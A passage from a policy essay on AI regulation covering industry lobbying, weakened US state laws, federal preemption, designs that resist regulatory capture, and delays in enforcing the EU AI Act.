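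The attacks could have decided such a close race, but so could several other factors. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Some observers even thought the attacks helped Bores by making him known as an opponent of the AI industry.

Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the campaign. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after the company's employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. Other legislators may still have learned to avoid AI legislation, and there is no way to count the bills they decided not to write. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

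By November many voters had turned against the industry. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters in 43 cities also chose to restrict data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats in Texas and Ohio used unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, a Republican senator lost even though Leading the Future spent more than $4 million trying to save her seat.

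It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. More than half of voters said in the exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but asking about a single topic tends to make it seem important. HR NEWS describes polls in which voters did not yet rank AI among the issues that decide their votes, and attributes much of the anger over data centres to electricity bills.

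The backlash makes politicians less afraid of campaign money, at least for now. It does not guarantee support for measures against catastrophic risks, since a local ban on data centres does nothing about a stolen model or an engineered virus. Voters may also lose interest within a year or two, while companies will still have their lobbyists. Legislators who want lasting rules should therefore use this period to set up bodies with their own staff and funding.

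### How state laws changed under pressure

Several state laws became weaker on the way to enactment, or afterwards:

| State | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024): reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, ability to shut models down, yearly outside audits, fines tied to training costs | SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection, fines of up to $1 million |
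| New York | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025: no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Amended RAISE Act: published frameworks, incident reports, a new state office, fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Colorado | 2024 act: duties to assess and prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | 2026 replacement: mainly duties to notify the people affected |

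Google, Meta, OpenAI and venture capital firms opposed SB 1047, but so did some academics and several Democratic members of Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, obtained many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered models based on their size, even if they weren't used in risky settings. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put these ideas into SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

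In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act close to California's law. The legislature dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and accepted a 90% cut in the maximum fines, but kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's.

All these changes went in the direction most of the industry wanted, which meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Harm to the public is harder to show, because the realistic alternative in California may have been a second veto. A modest law can also be a model for stronger ones. Illinois copied much of SB 53 and added the yearly audit that California had dropped. Newsom's veto therefore delayed some safeguards but did not stop other states from adopting them.

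Colorado's law shows that companies can also fight a rule after it has passed. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The original never took effect, because the legislature had set a late starting date and then postponed it. Legislators can reduce the risk that a law is replaced before it takes effect by making simple duties, such as incident reporting, start within a few months.

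Pressure can also come from the federal government. In Utah the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to have safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote, on the same day that Bores lost. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

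### The fight over preemption

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them all at once through preemption. Attempts to do this have failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law.

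Proposals in Congress became narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have overridden state laws for three years. Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the act would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that depend on a developer's size. In return, it would bar states from adding duties for AI developers in the areas it covers.

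The election made even this version unlikely. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill in which the federal rules would override weaker state laws but let states keep laws that protect people better. By early December Trahan had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* considers preemption by Congress far less likely now, but warns that new federal rules may fail to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats will have 56. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, which means at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if everyone votes. Committees can still summon executives and demand documents without the president's consent. Meanwhile, the administration can keep suing states and withholding broadband money.

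A federal minimum would also lead to disputes over which laws are stronger. Suppose federal law requires companies to report any serious intrusion within 72 hours, and a state requires a report within 24 hours but only after a death. The state law has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by letting states be stricter on each duty separately, so that a company would report all serious intrusions within 72 hours and deaths within 24.

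### The arguments for and against one national rule

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies need the same rules in all 50 states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports one of his examples, that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. He adds that small businesses suffer most and may withdraw from states with difficult rules.

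CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the association's own assumptions. In the same analysis, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

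The complaint that state rules conflict is reasonable for consumer laws but weaker for the laws on frontier developers. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions, so a company can usually comply with all three by following the strictest deadline. These laws also apply to only a handful of companies.

There is a good case for national rules on catastrophic risks, because a pathogen or an escaped AI system can cross state borders. Even Fiefia would leave such risks to the federal government. The dispute is mostly about what should happen until good federal rules exist. If Congress overrides state laws first, companies have less reason to support a federal replacement. A fair bargain would end the states' powers only once a federal agency is receiving reports and conducting audits, and would restore those powers if the agency loses its funding.

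### Who benefits from safety rules

Other critics argue that safety rules can protect the leading companies from competition. Dickinson expects new technology laws to favour large firms, which have the most say in writing them, and would rely on general laws against fraud and negligence instead. The objection is partly right, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million but only 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Exempting small companies, as the state laws mostly do, reduces this problem. Dickinson's alternative relies on liability, which is a poor substitute for preventing catastrophes.

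*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central regulator, but for a different reason. It argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that the greater concern is other groups whose income AI threatens, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. For example, a medical association might use a safety rule to block a diagnostic tool that works well. A regulator can guard against this by asking for evidence of harm and comparing the AI's results with those of human professionals.

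Anthropic's funding makes it hard to dismiss the suspicion of self-interest. Scripps News reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. According to HR NEWS, Anthropic required that its money not be spent on elections, but a gift for other purposes can free up other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and also expect to cope with them better than its rivals would.

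Legislators can examine the rule itself, since guessing at its sponsors' motives cannot settle the question. They can ask what it would cost a new company, whether it requires a method that only one developer uses, and whether independent experts would support it if a different company had proposed it. A rule that passes these checks is worth having even if one of its sponsors profits.

### Designing rules that resist capture

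Moss and Carpenter stress in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture varies in degree and kind, so a remedy should match the way companies exert influence.

Disclosure helps when the influence is hidden. Leading the Future's network includes a nonprofit that can run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors, and a law could require all such groups to name their donors. Disclosing companies' internal documents can be even more useful. Legal settlements in 1998 required American tobacco companies to release millions of internal papers, which let researchers show what the companies had known about smoking.

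Disclosure alone does not make advice reliable. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. Legislators therefore still need someone independent to check a report, even when they know who paid for it.

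Waiting periods make it harder to sell connections. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients were evidently paying for access as well as expertise. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

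Expecting a job in the private sector can also make officials stricter. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the US financial markets regulator and found that those who later joined law firms tended to have enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. A long ban on moving to industry would also put off engineers who can earn several times as much at an AI company. A sensible compromise would bar former officials from working for a company they supervised or lobbying their old office for a year or two, and pay them part of their salary during that time. If former officials start lobbying under the title of "adviser", the ban needs a broader definition of lobbying.

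Regulators need money that the companies they oversee cannot withhold. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it oversaw, and those banks could switch to another regulator. One bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15% of the office's revenue. The office knew of serious problems there but did little about them, and in 2008 the bank became the largest to fail in American history. If five AI developers paid equal shares of a regulator's budget, each would supply 20%. The fees should therefore go into a public fund that pays the regulator a fixed amount, and no company should be able to choose its regulator.

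Companies should not negotiate what they get for their fees either. Since 1992, drug makers have paid for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's review work under agreements that set deadlines for decisions. New drugs reached patients faster, but Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. An AI regulator under similar pressure might approve models shortly before each deadline, so outsiders should watch the dates of its decisions.

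Fixed funding protects a regulator only until legislators change the law that provides it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the central bank so that it does not depend on yearly budgets, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau may draw by almost half.

Publicly funded expertise reduces the need to rely on companies' claims. Hertel-Fernandez (2014) found that US state legislatures with fewer staff and shorter sessions were more likely to copy bills from a business-backed group. This is only a correlation, but a causal link is plausible, since part-time legislators without experts may welcome a finished text. The Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $20 million a year, gave Congress its own technical advice until Congress closed it in 1995. A new office would need engineers who can test models themselves, because if it only reviewed the companies'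 reports, the companies would still control the information. Wei and colleagues also recommend building such expertise in civil society, with funding from outside the industry.

Outside groups need a formal role because few can afford to track a rule for years. California makes utility companies pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to a decision about electricity or gas. Texas has a public office that represents consumers in insurance matters. Daniel Schwarcz's chapter in the Tobin Project's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* covers programmes of this kind. For AI, a public advocate could have the right to read unredacted audits, comment on draft rules and sue the regulator if it ignores its own law. Tran and colleagues found that universities and civil society groups cite more sources than companies in comments of equal length, so paying for their time would probably bring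 regulators more evidence.

Industry could also capture the advocate. A rival company might finance the groups that speak for the public, or a government might appoint someone sympathetic to the industry. Groups that receive public money should therefore disclose their other funders, and a legislature could let both main parties choose advocates for fixed terms. If an advocate never challenges the regulator in public, or always supports the same company, the legislature should investigate before renewing the appointment.

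## Making public institutions act in time

A legislature can resist industry pressure and still pass a rule too late to help. Institutional lag builds up in five stages: officials have to recognise a problem, politicians have to decide to act on it, somebody has to draft the law and its technical details, an authority has to hire people who understand the subject, and those people have to enforce the rules. A remedy for one stage may do nothing for the others. Hiring more engineers, for example, doesn't help a divided parliament decide what it wants.

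### Where the time went in the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, 63 months later.

| Stage | What the EU did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Discussion paper in February 2020, proposal in April 2021 | 14 months |
| Deciding | Negotiations until final approval in May 2024 | 37 months |
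| Drafting details | Code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, standards for high-risk systems still missing in July 2026 | 14 months for the code, more than two years for the standards |
| Staffing | AI Office set up in early 2024, about 36 people working on the most capable models in July 2026 | More than two years so far |
| Enforcing | Powers from 2 August 2026, first formal questions later that month | Less than four weeks |

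Deciding on the EU's AI Act was the longest stage, partly because the technology changed during the negotiations. The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, such as sorting job applications, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A year later, France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding rules for such models. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* records that the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them for another year.

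California was quicker. Its first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, dates from February 2024, and SB 53 took effect 23 months later, even though the governor vetoed SB 1047. But SB 53's transparency duties don't depend on technical standards.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The AI Act's strictest duties for AI systems, as opposed to models, apply to "high-risk" uses. These include uses in hiring, education and policing, and use as a safety component in products such as lifts. The duties for the first group were due to start in August 2026 and those for products in August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

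The official explanation is that technical standards were late and national governments were slow to set up authorities, which made compliance more expensive than expected. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the standards bodies missed their deadline in autumn 2025 and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. By March, only eight of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities. DQS sells certification, so it has an interest in these rules, but Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the same kinds of delay. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) adds that strict enforcement would have started slowly anyway, because national authorities still had to hire and train staff.

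Critics blame lobbying for the postponement. *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025) reported that the proposal followed objections from large technology companies. Liberties, a civil liberties group, also blames pressure from the US, Danish and German governments. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* complains that the Commission made no proper impact assessment and did not consult the Advisory Forum, a body the AI Act provides for, because nobody had set it up yet. The forum held only its second meeting in November 2026, months after the postponement became law. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) objects for the opposite reason, that the EU delayed the rules without fixing what the article considers overregulation.

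The missing standards explain only part of the delay. Companies also have to enter high-risk systems in an EU database, which hardly depends on technical standards. According to Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, the Commission has delayed that too. It could have kept the simpler duties on schedule and postponed only those that needed standards.

The EU postponed the duties much faster than it had agreed on them. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. Changing dates is easier than writing a law, but the approaching deadline also gave everyone a reason to finish. The same regulation bans AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026, about five months after final approval. The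 harm was easy to see, and the ban did not have to wait for a technical standard.

### What a delay of 16 months costs

One way to measure the cost of delay is by how much AI improves in the meantime. METR tracks the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the best models complete about half the time. If that length doubles every *d* months, a delay of *t* months multiplies it by

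2^(t/d)

The AI Act's first group of high-risk duties starts 16 months late. If the length of task that AI models can handle doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, it grows 16-fold during the delay. If it doubles every seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025, it grows about fivefold. If models could handle 16-hour tasks at the start of the delay, by the end they would handle tasks of 256 hours (more than six working weeks) at the faster rate and 78 hours at the slower one. Even at the slower rate, task length doubles nine times over the 63 months from the Act's proposal to its enforcement, a 512-fold increase.

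The trend could slow, because companies cannot keep increasing their spending on chips at the same rate forever, or it could speed up if AI accelerates AI research. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for many jobs.

The calculation also measures capability rather than harm. A program that sorts job applications doesn't become 16 times as unfair because other models can write longer programs. The EU's main protection against engineered pathogens and loss of control comes from its rules for general-purpose models, which it did not postpone.

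The delay also does more direct harm, because products already on the market are exempt. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. If companies launched 100 such systems a month, the 16-month delay would exempt another 1,600.

Smaller delays also add up. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system under the office's supervision, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and at the faster rate the length of task that AI can handle doubles in that time.

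### Laws with triggers

A legislature can save time by deciding in advance what happens when a trigger occurs. The European Commission originally proposed such a trigger for the AI Act's high-risk duties. According to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the duties for listed uses would have started six months after the Commission found that standards or other guidance were ready, and those for products after 12 months. The latest possible start dates were December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. If the Commission had made that finding in January 2027, the first duties would have started in July, five months earlier than they now will. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which Parliament preferred because companies could plan for them, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026).

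The proposed trigger depended on the institutions that were already late, so the Commission could have delayed the duties by doing nothing, at least until the final dates. A 1984 US law on hazardous waste instead gave industry a reason to want standards finished on time. If the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards, a ban on burying the waste would take effect automatically. An AI law could similarly forbid the release of models above a certain capability until the regulator has published its safety tests. The regulator might publish weak tests just to meet the deadline, so independent experts should review them.

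Triggers can also measure the wrong thing. In 2012 many US states lost extended unemployment benefits while unemployment was still high, because the trigger required the rate to be higher than in previous years. An AI law triggered by training compute could fail similarly if developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute.

Mehta proposes a compromise, modelled on bank regulation, for the early warning system. A "Capability Surge Index" would rise when the combined compute-at-risk of the most important developers grows quickly. Danger tests and benchmark trends would provide faster signals. The government coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide not to tighten the rules. This discretion protects companies from tighter rules when the index is wrong, but it also lets a coordinator under political pressure dismiss a correct warning. A second body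 should therefore be able to order the tighter rules if the coordinator gives poor reasons for not doing so.

### Delegated powers, expiry dates and reviews

A legislature can also let an agency update the details of a law. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, which is far quicker than negotiating a new law. This approach fails if the agency never uses its power or a court rules that the agency exceeded it. Since 2024, US courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so American legislators need to describe such powers precisely.

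Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a law, but it may still make temporary powers permanent or let a widely supported law lapse. Several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent. The US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 during a budget dispute, despite broad support from both parties.

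Emergency powers over companies and citizens should therefore expire unless the legislature votes to keep them, while duties that protect the public, such as incident reporting, should continue unless it votes to end them. Compulsory reviews can bring both kinds of rules up to date. Mehta proposes revising the list of reportable dangers at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new ones. But reviews also let a new government weaken a rule. In 2023, the US government made it easier to place large financial companies under stricter supervision, and in 2026 it proposed partly reversing this change.

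### Hiring staff for the EU AI Office

The AI Office can demand documents, test models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Its model evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, gives an estimate that the work probably needs more than 150 people, and blames slow hiring largely on rigid EU pay scales. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people. Even if all of them join the unit, its 74 staff would be about half the estimated need.

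Staff turnover makes the gap harder to close. If the unit hired six people a month and lost nobody, it would grow from 36 to 150 in 19 months. If two people left each month, it would need more than 28 months. Better pay for existing staff may therefore help as much as faster recruitment. In the new regulation, the EU calls for adequate resources and enough permanent technical staff, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

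The office did start quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some were about safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents by late November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

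Information requests have limited value if nobody can check the answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own statements. They want the EU to be able to verify compute use and test results itself. If the office keeps sending questions but never tests a model, it is probably short of specialists, political support or both. President Trump's threat of retaliation in July, after the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, could weaken that support. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

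### Technical institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain shows that a government can hire specialists quickly. In June 2023 the responsible ministry had one full-time researcher working on frontier AI. A new taskforce with £100 million and the prime minister's support recruited from universities and AI companies, at salaries well above normal civil service pay. That November it became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI), and it published its first test results in May 2024. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

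The government announced the American institute in November 2023, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for its first year. The British sum covered more than one year, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the American institute still began with much less. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and gave it a new mandate. Mehta notes that CAISI's evaluations now concentrate on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks, which leaves less room for work on loss of control.

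Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. They depend on voluntary agreements, which a company could end after an unwelcome result. The EU has the opposite problem, with strong legal powers but few specialists. A country needs both, and could combine them by letting a well-staffed institute run tests for the authority with the legal right to demand them. The AI Act already allows the Commission to appoint outside experts for this.

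Secondment, in which a university, company or another agency lends staff for a year or two, fills gaps even faster. But seconded staff take their knowledge with them when they leave, and those on loan from an AI company may have to judge their own employer. New recruits are also easy to dismiss. The Biden administration hired more than 200 AI specialists, but in early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of federal employees on probation, most of them recent hires. An institute with its own founding law, a budget for several years and permanent contracts would be harder to dismantle.

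### AI tools for officials

Officials can use AI to compare bills, summarise public comments and draft technical rules. Carvão and colleagues warn that many already use commercial language models to interpret or score AI laws, although the results change with the model and the wording of the question. The results also reflect value judgements that users rarely see. An official can reduce these problems by running the same question through several models and checking the answers against the original text. Using a model from a company that the law would regulate also creates a conflict of interest.

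AI can shorten only some stages. Suppose drafting takes 12 of the 63 months between a proposal and its enforcement, and AI makes it four times as fast. Drafting would then take three months and the whole process 54, about 14% less. Politicians would still spend three years negotiating. AI might save more time in enforcement, where a small team could use it to read company records and choose which companies to investigate.

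### Why governments were fast on COVID-19 and slow on climate change

The US government moved quickly in 2020. President Trump signed a relief law on 27 March, 16 days after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic, and the first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks later. By early June the tax authority had sent 159 million payments worth about $267 billion. In July the government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine if regulators approved it, months before anyone knew whether it worked.

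Paying so quickly led to mistakes. Government auditors found that almost 1.1 million payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, had gone to dead people. That was about half a percent of the money, a small loss compared with the harm of making everyone wait. The tax authority could pay quickly because it already had most people's names, incomes and bank details. Many people who applied for unemployment benefits waited much longer, because state offices relied on outdated computer systems.

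Climate policy has been far slower. The scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun. Congress passed its first very large climate law 34 years later, in 2022, and in 2025 it ended many of that law's tax credits early. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

Scientists warned about both COVID-19 and climate change, but COVID-19 killed people within weeks and its victims were easy to count. Most voters gained from the relief payments, and vaccine makers wanted the contracts. Climate policy imposes costs now for benefits that come decades later, often in other countries, and powerful industries oppose it. Some AI measures resemble the pandemic response. Governments could probably pay displaced workers or buy protective equipment quickly if they had payment registers and supply contracts ready. Limits on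 AI development are more like climate policy, at least until an incident makes the danger obvious.

### Whether a pause would give governments time to adapt

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak uses this contrast to question the argument that pausing AI would help society adapt. He finds the argument that a pause would give safety researchers time more convincing.

The EU timetable supports his doubt, although two examples do not prove a general rule. A 12-month pause would last less than a third of the 37 months the EU took to agree on the AI Act. A government that started from nothing would probably still be negotiating when the pause ended. Pressure to act might even fall, because the danger would seem less urgent once AI had stopped improving.

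The same 12 months could be very useful to a government that has already passed a law. Britain went from having one researcher to publishing test results in only 11 months. In that time, the AI Office could hire dozens of specialists, and hospitals could replace some of their outdated systems. A pause therefore allows more adaptation if governments do the political work before it begins.

Fixed deadlines help too. In the late 1990s, many computer systems could not handle dates after 1999. Everyone knew when they would fail and roughly how to fix them, and the US government spent more than $8 billion on its own repairs. Experts still disagree about how much of the worldwide spending was necessary, but few important systems broke down. During a pause, governments could imitate this with a public list of tasks, each with a responsible office, a budget and a date. Monthly progress reports would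 show early whether officials were using the time. Ending the pause only when the list was finished would be riskier, because slow officials or opponents of AI could then extend the pause indefinitely.

### The danger of acting too fast

A rule made quickly can lock in a response to the wrong problem. Carvão and colleagues describe this as the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what it will do, but expensive to change once its effects are clear, because people depend on it by then. If the EU had passed the AI Act within a year of the proposal, it would have lacked the chapter on general-purpose models, which is now the part most relevant to catastrophic risks.

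Passing a rough rule now and replacing it later can prevent more harm than waiting for a better one. Suppose AI causes 10 units of harm a month over five years. A rough rule passed today would prevent 30% of it, and a better rule passed 16 months from now would prevent 60% from then on. The rough rule alone prevents 180 units in total. Waiting for the better rule prevents 264, all in the last 44 months. Passing the rough rule now and replacing it with the better one after 16 months prevents 312. The advantage grows if the early months bring a risk of irreversible harm. It disappears if the first rule creates a group that blocks the second, or if the first rule's drawbacks outweigh the 48 units of harm it prevents in the meantime.

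Hasty legislation is more dangerous when it gives the executive new powers. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The government later used one section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The public learned of this only in 2013, and an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never allowed it. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no expiry date. Parliament ended that arrangement in June but gave the government other emergency powers.

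Barak expects measures planned in advance to produce better policy than a backlash would, and warns against panic, whether about AI models or about China. A legislature can prepare by debating emergency AI laws before a crisis and keeping the drafts ready for a vote. Each draft should name the evidence that would justify it, the official who may act and the court that can stop that official. Legislators would then have to explain any powers they added to the draft during a crisis.
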